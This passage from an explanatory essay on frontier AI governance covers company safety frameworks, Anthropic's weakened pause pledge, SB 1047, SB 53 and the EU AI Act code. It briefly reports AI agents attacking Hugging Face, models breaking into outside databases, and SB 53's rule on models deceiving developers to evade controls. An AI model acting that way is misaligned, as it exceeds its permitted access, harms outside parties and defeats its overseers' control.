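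OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works in much the same way. The April 2025 version covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, also as a precaution, without firm proof.

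Insiders at Anthropic and OpenAI control their companies' safety policies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. Since April 2025, OpenAI has also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but it would have to announce the change publicly.

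Anthropic has often used its freedom to change its safety policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 edition) lists nine versions since 2023, four of them from the five months after version 3.0. Frequent revision lets a company correct early mistakes, but it also lets the company adjust a requirement just before having to meet it. In version 2.2, effective 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its stricter security level had to stop, and it activated that level later the same month.

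### Version 3.0 and the pledge to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this pledge with a much more conditional one.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has two lists for each danger, one of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic expects to satisfy both lists for models that could help with ordinary chemical and biological weapons. The lists differ more for more powerful models. If a model could compress two years of AI progress (at the pace of 2018 to 2024) into one, Anthropic thinks the industry should provide a strong argument that even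 attackers backed by leading states could not steal its weights. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, full records of AI development and systematic tests of such a model's behaviour, but no particular level of safety.

Anthropic still promises to delay such a model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

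Anthropic argues mainly that a pause by one developer might make the world less safe. Others would continue, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In 2023 Anthropic hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but its evidence was too ambiguous and American politics turned towards competitiveness and growth. It also doubted that one company could meet the strictest requirements. RAND considered security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made its higher levels easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

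Critics object mainly to the loss of a hard commitment. A pledge to pause matters most when rivals are racing ahead, and version 3.0 exempts Anthropic in that situation unless all of them have strong safeguards. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a significant lead. The Seoul pledge it had signed made no exception for rivals' actions. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a prominent commentator on AI, reads the company's later stock market filing as confirmation that it will not slow down alone. He also says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI helps to build better AI. If so, a pause would do it serious harm.

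In Anthropic's defence, the pledge was never binding, and earlier versions warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. Although Version 3.0 requires less of Anthropic, it gives outsiders more information and makes problems easier to detect. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and commission a yearly outside check that it followed its procedures. Outside experts must review a risk report if it covers a model in the most powerful category and the public version leaves out important information.

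The two-date example of the developer that promised to pause fits this case fairly well. The first date was September 2023, when the promise gained Anthropic some trust. The second had not arrived by February 2026, since Anthropic said that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, though the company could see it coming. In the example, if a rival kept training, continuing was worth 10 to the developer and pausing only 2, so it took a large expected penalty to make the developer keep its promise. But a company that rewrites its own policy commits no breach, so it faces no penalty beyond the damage to its reputation.

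Suppose breaking a promise to pause would do damage worth 3 to a developer's reputation. If rivals are still training, the developer gains 8 by continuing, so it breaks the old promise. A developer far ahead of its rivals loses less by waiting, because customers have nowhere better to go. Pausing might then be worth 9 and the gain from continuing only 1, so the developer keeps its word. Version 3.0 therefore retains the promise mainly for cases in which the developer would lose little by keeping it, which makes the promise easier to believe but less useful to the public.

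The example assumes that the developer continues for its own gain. If Anthropic is right that pausing while others continue would harm everyone, the original promise was a mistake rather than a case of time inconsistency. Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is true, because a company that dropped its promise for profit would give the same reason. Companies sometimes pause without a pledge, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with some of their training in the summer of 2026.

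### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company under Delaware law whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. If the directors ignore that purpose, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue, so a member of the public who fears that a model is dangerous cannot sue on those grounds.

Anthropic added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a gradually increasing number of the company's directors (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). Anthropic designed the trust for five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors.

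Nearly all the trust's influence comes from its power to elect and remove a majority of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, counts seven board seats in early October 2026, four of which belonged to the trust. One of those four had been vacant since May. The six sitting directors were split evenly between the trust's appointees and the rest, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The trustees therefore went about five months without the majority they were entitled to, because they had not filled the seat.

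Version 3.0 gave the trust one direct veto. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a model largely because its rivals' models are as dangerous, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. The trust can also declare a public report too heavily redacted, which triggers an outside review if the model is powerful enough. It has no vote on other releases. The trust can't dismiss the chief executive (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), but the directors it elects could. Anthropic must notify the trust before some actions, such as handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but the trust can object only through those directors.

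It is less clear who can terminate the trust. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could do so, but loops found no such mechanism in the company's certificate of incorporation and presumed it was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

Anthropic has since planned to give its founders more power. On 26 October 2026 it filed to sell shares to the public. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders would together hold one share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, selling more shares would not dilute this majority, and the founders would normally decide by majority how to cast the vote, so four of them could control it. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic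 IPO Live*, concludes that public shareholders could never outvote the founders.

Mowshowitz goes further and argues that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. If so, the trust protects the company's mission better against outside investors than against the people who run the company. The trust's control also exempts Anthropic from the stock exchange's usual rule that an independent committee must nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

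### OpenAI's foundation and two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a non-profit, which later set up a company to raise money. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed separating the two. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the plan, describes the proposed non-profit as a philanthropic body with no explicit connection to AI safety. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities.

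They used this power to bargain. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced on 28 October 2025, after more than a year of review, that the state would not object to a revised plan. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control of the company, which became a public benefit corporation like Anthropic. The foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can stop a product's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, so they can't weigh a safety measure against lost profit.

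The attorneys general also receive regular reports, and OpenAI must give them 21 days' notice before it restricts the foundation's rights. They can go to court if OpenAI breaks the conditions. Anthropic's trust has no comparable outside enforcer.

| Decision | Anthropic's trust | OpenAI's foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a model | Veto only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on what rivals are doing | Its safety committee can stop any release |
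| Dismissal of the chief executive | Only through the directors it elects | Only through the directors it appoints |
| Change to the safety policy | The board must consult it but can go ahead without its consent | No separate veto, but it can replace the directors |
| Loss of its own powers | Depends partly on an agreement that was unpublished in early October 2026 | Attorneys general get notice and can sue |

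The foundation's powers look stronger, but they matter only if it is willing to use them. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, an American consumer group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control "is illusory" because the non-profit had never imposed its values on the company. The non-profit had tried at least once, in November 2023, when its board used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave with him, and within five days pressure from staff and investors forced the board to take him back.

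The two boards also share most of their members. The conditions required the non-profit to have, within a year, at least two directors who do not also serve on the company's board. Two independent directors can question a product, but they can't outvote colleagues who have already approved it as company directors.

OpenAI cannot cancel the conditions alone, so they are binding in a way that neither company's safety framework is. But it can ask for easier terms, and an observer quoted by Fortune in June 2026 would not be surprised if it did so when its structure made it harder to get a good share price. Both states elect their attorneys general, and a later one may be less willing to refuse such a request.

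### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three months after the first White House promises. The order made part of them a legal duty. Any company developing a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, roughly five times the estimate for GPT-4, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, its security measures for the weights, and the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

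The order's reporting requirement was meant only to let the government know what companies were building. The order did not require a company to make a model safe, pass a test or wait for permission, so a developer could report that its model had given good advice on nerve agents and release it the next day.

A president needs a law to create such a duty. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War statute that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. Wilful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine is too small to deter a frontier developer, though the threat of prison might deter its managers. Critics thought Biden had stretched a law about military supplies to cover commercial software, and no court ruled on the question before the order ended.

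The Commerce Department began requiring reports from companies in early 2024. In July, the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal the executive order behind the requirement, so companies had six months' warning that the requirement might not last. In September, the department proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports, but did not finish it before the administration changed. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

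Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months, although it was backed by a statute and penalties. Anthropic's pledge to pause had neither and lasted 29 months. Anthropic kept the same chief executive throughout, while the presidency passed to Donald Trump, who had campaigned against the order.

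## From a university working group to California law, 2024 to 2026

In February 2024, while Biden's executive order was still in force, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047). The bill would have put stricter rules into a state statute, which a president could not revoke by executive order. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked three scholars for advice. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed a milder law, SB 53, which takes much of its approach and some of its wording from their report.

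### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 would have covered models that took 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). Before training, the developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, a way to shut the whole system down, and reasonable measures to prevent critical harm. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable such harm, and the bill would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have set auditing standards and updated the definition of a covered model. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

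The penalties would have applied if a model killed or injured someone, damaged or stole property, or put public safety at imminent risk. A first offence could have brought a fine of up to 10% of what the developer spent on computing to train the model, and a repeat offence up to 30%. If the computing cost $100 million, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. Tying the fines to the cost of training would have kept them from becoming a minor expense as the industry grew. The state's attorney general could also have asked a court to order a developer to stop.

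SB 1047 therefore had all five parts of an enforceable rule. However, its duties relied heavily on the words "reasonable" and "unreasonable", and courts would have needed years to settle what these words meant for AI.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models could also cause harm. He also complained that it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of how people used it. He wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning evidence about what AI systems can do and how fast that is changing. But he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing.

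Newsom's first objection seems inconsistent with his signing of SB 53, which covers models of the same size and reserves most of its duties for companies with high revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry. Newsom may have vetoed the bill both because the industry objected and because he wanted better evidence.

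### The working group

Newsom turned to Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes, who heads Berkeley's college of computing, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. He asked them to "help California develop workable guardrails", as quoted in Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, and to supply the trajectory analysis he had found missing from SB 1047. The lead writers were Rishi Bommasani, the Stanford researcher who wants NeurIPS to state what AI scientists agree on, and Scott Singer of Carnegie. All of them worked as individual scholars, not on behalf of their institutions.

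The group published a draft on 18 March 2025. Its 24 named reviewers included Yoshua Bengio, who fears that people may lose control of AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who expects AI to be a fairly normal technology. The Oxford centres also had a small part, through Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Miles Brundage, one of the two people hired for the joint centre a decade earlier. None of the reviewers listed an AI company as their affiliation. The group then invited comments through a public form and published the final version on 17 June.

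Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) had to update the evidence in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* even in those three months. In February, Anthropic had reported a substantial probability that its next model would need stricter safeguards against weapons misuse, and by May it had applied them. In April, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological threats. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its early warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. These were the companies' own assessments, but the report also cites outside research in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists.

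The report takes no position on any bill, and it leaves out jobs, data centres and many kinds of misuse. This made it easier for Newsom to accept, since it did not criticise his veto. It also left the legislature to decide how much to adopt.

### Evidence about harms that have not happened

Newsom had asked for an empirical basis, but most of the harms had not occurred. The group therefore counted simulations, tests in which experts attack a model, and comparisons with earlier industries as evidence, along with observed harm. In its report, the group argued that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without seeing one explode. For AI, it advised policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with, say, a search engine.

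The report bases much of its argument on three histories. The internet's designers made early technical choices that persisted after the risks became clear, so the report concludes that governments should act while a design is still easy to change. Tobacco companies suppressed research on the harm their products did, which limited consumers' choices and weakened state policy. Oil companies documented the risks of climate change internally while misrepresenting important data in public, so the report recommends using companies' expertise but having their claims checked independently. It also briefly cites pesticide rules, building codes and seat belt requirements as regulation that worked without stopping innovation.

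These comparisons are useful, but the choice of cases favours the conclusion, because secrecy or delay did harm in all three main cases. A sceptic could have chosen an industry such as civil nuclear power, where early caution may have done harm because slower construction probably meant burning more coal. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that no two cases are entirely parallel and say they do not mean to attribute the motives of tobacco or oil companies to AI developers.

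Another difference matters more for the design of a law. The tobacco companies knew that smoking caused cancer and hid it, whereas AI developers often do not know what their own models can do. Anthropic, for example, could not establish whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. A duty to disclose makes a company reveal what it knows, but it produces new knowledge only if it also requires the company to run tests.

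The first three of the report's eight principles are that policymakers should balance benefits against material risks, use many types of evidence, and take early choices seriously because they are hard to reverse. The fourth is that policy should protect consumers, draw on industry's expertise and reward the developers with the safest practices. The fifth is that more transparency should improve accountability, competition and public trust, and the sixth lists whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and published information as the main ways to increase it. The seventh is that governments should also collect reports of harm after release. The eighth is that the thresholds that decide who must comply should suit the purpose of the rule and be replaceable when they stop working.

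The report sums this up as "trust but verify", a Russian proverb that Ronald Reagan liked to quote in nuclear arms negotiations. Companies would design their own precautions, and others would check them.

### How the advice became a bill

SB 53 began in January 2025 as a narrower bill about whistleblowers and public computing. On 9 July, three weeks after the final report, Wiener announced amendments that turned it into a transparency bill. The timing was good because the United States Senate had just voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI.

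The academics' influence is easy to document because legislators copied from their report. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the enacted text, shows that the law's opening findings include the report's fourth principle word for word and most of its first. This is much firmer evidence than the University of Oxford could offer for its influence on parliamentary committees. However, the findings impose no duties, and the parts of the bill that imposed duties changed a good deal over the summer.

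At a hearing on 16 July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed amendments to bring Wiener's bill closer to the report. These included yearly audits, which would start in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow. Amendments in early September removed the audits and much else to meet opponents' objections.

| Working group's advice | The bill at its strongest, summer 2025 | The law |
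|---|---|---|
| Publish how companies manage risk | Safety protocols in specific detail; assessments of internal use made public | Frameworks that describe the company's approach; only summaries of internal-use assessments, sent to the state in confidence |
| Collect reports of harm | Includes stolen weights, and loss of control that damages property | Stolen weights and loss of control count only if someone dies or is hurt |
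| Protect whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees whose job concerns the most serious risks |
| Use outside evaluators | Yearly audits from 2030 | Companies describe how they use outsiders, if they do |
| Keep thresholds up to date | Attorney general could redefine a large developer | A state department makes yearly recommendations to the legislature |

The maximum penalty also fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the revenue at which a developer counts as large rose from $100 million to $500 million. But at least one change made the law stricter, since a risk now counts as catastrophic if it threatens death or serious injury to more than 50 people, down from 100 in the July bill.

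Legislators wanted to spare start-ups the paperwork, but the revenue test contradicts the report, which cautions against the customary thresholds based on company size. The report notes that small firms can build influential and potentially risky models, and gives the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted this passage against the bill, though they were not asking for heavier regulation of small firms. The report also warns that a company-size test can catch a huge firm in another industry that is only experimenting with AI, but SB 53 would cover such a firm only if it trained a frontier model.

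Losing the audits damaged the original design more than any other change. "Trust but verify" requires someone to verify, and after September the bill left that mostly to the companies' own employees.

### The law in five parts

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its formal name is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

The company's main duty is to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages the risks of using a model internally. With each new frontier model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outsiders took part in them. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith and on reasonable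 grounds. It can redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe and justify the redactions where it can and keep the full text for five years.

A company can change its framework at any time. If the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Under the law, a developer could therefore drop a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but it would have to justify the change publicly if the pledge was in its framework.

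Under the law, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages, but it still excludes computing done when the model answers questions. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only large frontier developers need a framework. Smaller ones must report incidents and publish basic facts about a model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

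California relies on reports to detect critical safety incidents. A developer must report an incident to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, which follows the working group's advice to combine compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. The office must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review those from the public.

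If a thief copied the weights of a frontier model on 1 March and the developer noticed the same day, the July bill would have required the developer to report the theft by 16 March. Under the law, the developer need not report it as long as nobody is hurt. If the thief used the model in April to disable a hospital's computers and a patient died, the developer would then have to report the theft within 15 days of discovering the incident. By then copies could be anywhere, and the state would have lost the month in which a warning might have helped. The same narrowing makes it doubtful that the law covered the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which nobody was physically hurt.

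A developer must report one type of incident even if nobody is injured. This is when a model deceives the developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception happened in a test designed to provoke it.

Whistleblowers are the other source of information. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable colleague about a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. If an employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The court can also award the employee's legal fees. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who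 complained.

But "covered employee" means someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who sees something alarming does not qualify, nor does a contractor hired to attack the model. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report illegal conduct, but a dangerous act may break no law. The working group had made this point and suggested that policymakers consider protecting a broader range of good-faith reports.

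Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, but the law gives it no power to inspect a company or stop a release.

Only large frontier developers face a civil penalty, of up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. A smaller frontier developer that hides an incident also breaks the law but does not risk this fine, though the state may be able to use other laws against it.

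Even if the attorney general caught every breach and won every case, a $1 million fine would deter only breaches worth less than that to the developer. The smallest company that the law counts as large takes in $1 million in revenue about every 18 hours. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court that counted each misleading document or each day of delay separately could impose a much larger total fine. The trade groups thought the penalty was too high for what might be a paperwork error. They wanted companies to have 60 days to correct a mistake before the state could fine them, and more time to investigate incidents. The law lets a developer amend its first report later, which partly addresses their concerns.

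### Keeping the law up to date

Compute thresholds become outdated as methods improve, and the working group wanted a way to revise both the number and the measure used. Earlier drafts let the attorney general make these changes by regulation. In the final version, as Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes, the Department of Technology instead makes recommendations to the legislature, the first of which are due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply to it, and whether an outsider could verify this.

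This arrangement requires review but has no automatic expiry. That suits long-term rules, but the threshold stays the same if nobody acts. If efficiency triples each year, the legislature will have to cut the threshold to a tenth of its present level by late 2027 to keep up, then cut it tenfold again about two years later. An attorney general could have acted faster, though with a weaker democratic mandate and under heavy lobbying.

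SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal rule, but breaking it also violates the state law. This spares companies from reporting twice and gives Congress a standard to match. However, Congress could override SB 53 with a weaker law that pre-empts state rules. President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 to discourage state regulation of AI, but Wiblin points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that pre-emption requires an act of Congress.

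### CalCompute

SB 53 also aims to spread the benefits of AI through CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give start-ups and academic researchers free or cheap access to the hardware for building and studying large models. The University of California would run it if possible. Wiener had already included CalCompute in SB 1047, so the idea did not come from the working group.

It could also help with safety. University researchers cannot check a company's claims about a large model if they lack the computers to run a comparable one, a gap the Assembly committee mentions. A state that wants those claims independently verified therefore has some reason to pay for the computers.

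However, the law only creates a plan for the cluster. A consortium of 14 members, from universities, trade unions, public interest groups and the technology field, is to report by 1 January 2027 on what the cluster would cost, who should govern it and who could use it, and then dissolve. This part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it, whereas the risk rules in SB 53 cost the state little and came into force at once. In November 2026 a new panel of advisers proposed a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Unless those fees become very large, the surcharge would not buy many chips.

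### The evidence dilemma

The Carnegie guide to carrying out the law appeared on 10 November 2026. Ziosi and colleagues base it on the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report. Legislators who act before they understand a fast-moving technology may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for better evidence, the harm may come first. This resembles Collingridge's dilemma, except that AI may change so fast that the evidence is out of date by the time anyone has it.

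They present SB 53 as a partial solution because it requires companies to produce evidence now and leaves specific limits for later. The risks have become less hypothetical since the law passed. Models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases, and the guide expects such incidents to become more frequent and more serious.

The guide treats several questions as open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework has to be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. The answer on detail could determine whether the main duty has any effect. A developer breaks the law if it departs from its own framework, so it can avoid almost all legal risk by keeping its promises vague. A court could enforce "We will not release a model that gives an amateur significant help with a biological weapon", but not "We consider biological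 risks in our release decisions". A cautious lawyer would recommend the second wording, and company frameworks were already vague before there was any fine for breaking them. The state can counter this only by insisting on detail, but the law gives it no explicit standard for doing so.

The guide warns that early choices of this kind will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It also accepts that further measures should follow SB 53. California needs better ways to evaluate models, fuller information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that does all the work of AI research. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so a mistake in California could spread to other states.

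### Is disclosure enough?

SB 53 is open to the criticism that a company can disclose a danger without reducing it. The law sets no safety standard, so a developer could publish a framework that promises little, keep to it, and still comply fully. Biden's executive order had the same limit.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) focuses on the lack of verification. The law binds companies to their own commitments but provides no systematic way to check them, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The advocacy group also quotes Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough". The complaint about verification concerns *p* in the deterrence formula, the chance that the state catches a breach and acts on it. A low *p* is worse when the fine is also small.

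Supporters reply that the country lacked the knowledge to do more. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, described SB 53 as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence. On this view, published frameworks let outsiders compare companies, incident reports show where things go wrong, and a later legislature can use this evidence to write stricter rules. Singer was a lead writer of the working group's report and then of the Carnegie guide, so the people who designed the approach also wrote its best-known defence and the manual for applying it. They know the law unusually well, but someone else should probably judge whether it works.

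Anthropic, which supported the bill, gave a different reason. It wrote to the committee that without the law, companies could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. This is the reasoning of a developer that would gain from being forced to keep its promise. It also fits Anthropic's later conduct fairly well. Five months after SB 53 became law, the company weakened its pledge to pause but kept publishing its risk reports, so the law may have secured disclosure and little else.

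The best test of the supporters' argument is whether the evidence reaches anyone who can use it. Incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' complaints are exempt from California's public records law. The state may pass them to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies, and from January 2027 it must publish yearly summaries that leave out companies' names. There are good reasons for this secrecy, since a detailed report could help attackers. But it also meant that in the law's first year the public could not tell how many incidents, if any, developers had reported.

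Reporting also depends on the developer noticing the incident, because the 15 days start at discovery. Poor monitoring can therefore postpone the duty indefinitely. This weakness was visible in the summer of 2026. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI said it learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI, which had opposed Wiener's 2024 bill, afterwards asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted compulsory monitoring of models during training and testing.

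### Enforcement in the first year

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of any action to collect a penalty under SB 53. In February, when the law was a month old, Wiener said it was too soon to judge.

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under laws that predate SB 53. The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, and CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the same two grounds. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, so it would have to prove 400 violations to match one maximum fine under SB 53.

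Besides money, Bonta wants a court order making OpenAI monitor its models and secure its testing environments, which is probably the main reason he is using the older laws. SB 53 lets him seek only a fine when a developer breaches it, so California's first big case about frontier AI safety relies on general business law. SB 1047 would have let him seek this kind of order.

Several ideas that legislators cut are now returning. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on independent auditors (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Wiener had predicted that audits might come back under the next governor, so this was sooner than he expected. In an executive order, Newsom also asked for further proposals within two months, including a wider definition of a critical safety incident (Random Length News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill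 Switch"*, 2026).

Four advisers answered on 18 November. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists them, including three professors, one of whom, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins, had reviewed the working group's draft. The advisers' proposals would cut the time for reporting incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and protect whistleblowers who are contractors or former employees. Developers would have to undergo independent testing and show that they can shut a model down in an emergency, as SB 1047 would have required two years earlier. The state would set baseline safety standards and could order a shutdown, which goes well beyond "trust but verify".

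These proposals were not yet law in early December. The legislature was due back on 7 December, and Xavier Becerra, who takes over from Newsom as governor in January, had promised to follow through on them.

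## The European Union's code of practice and its enforcement, 2024 to 2026

In November 2026 Newsom's advisers wanted California to have the power to order a dangerous model shut down. The European Commission, the European Union's executive, had held a similar power since 2 August. That power comes from the AI Act, a 2024 law that sets broad duties for developers of general-purpose AI models. A separate code of practice explains how to meet those duties. Academics, including several from Oxford and Cambridge, led its drafting.

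### The duties in the Act

EU law defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can serve many tasks and be built into many products. Under the Commission's guidelines, this means a model that can generate language and took more than 10²³ FLOP to train, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Article 53 requires the developer to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

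Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses this risk. The developer must test the model, including by attacking it, and assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the computers that hold it. These duties also apply to models released under an open licence (Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026).

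The European threshold is a tenth of California's and has no accompanying revenue test. It is also easier to update, because the Commission can change it unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, whereas changing California's requires a new law.

But a duty to "assess and mitigate" risk is about as vague as the "reasonable" measures in SB 1047. A developer could claim that an afternoon of testing was enough, and a court would have little basis for judging that claim. The code of practice was meant to make the duty more specific.

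### Who wrote the code

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sought participants in the summer of 2024. COMMUNIA's *Multi-stakeholder consultation future-proof AI Act* gives 25 August as the deadline for joining the whole process. Almost 1,000 people joined, from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments. Thirteen independent experts chaired the work and wrote the text.

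Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna and Marietje Schaake of Stanford chaired the working groups behind the safety and security chapter. Their six vice-chairs included Marta Ziosi, then at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Nitarshan Rajkumar of Cambridge. Rishi Bommasani, later a lead writer of the California report, was a vice-chair for the transparency chapter.

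This is probably the closest anyone has come to the plan of 2015. Researchers from Oxford and Cambridge helped to write detailed rules for AI companies, and a government can fine companies that break the law behind the rules. However, the researchers did this two years after ChatGPT came out, rather than before the technology arrived, and politicians had already made the main choices in the law that the rules add detail to.

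### Three drafts and a final text

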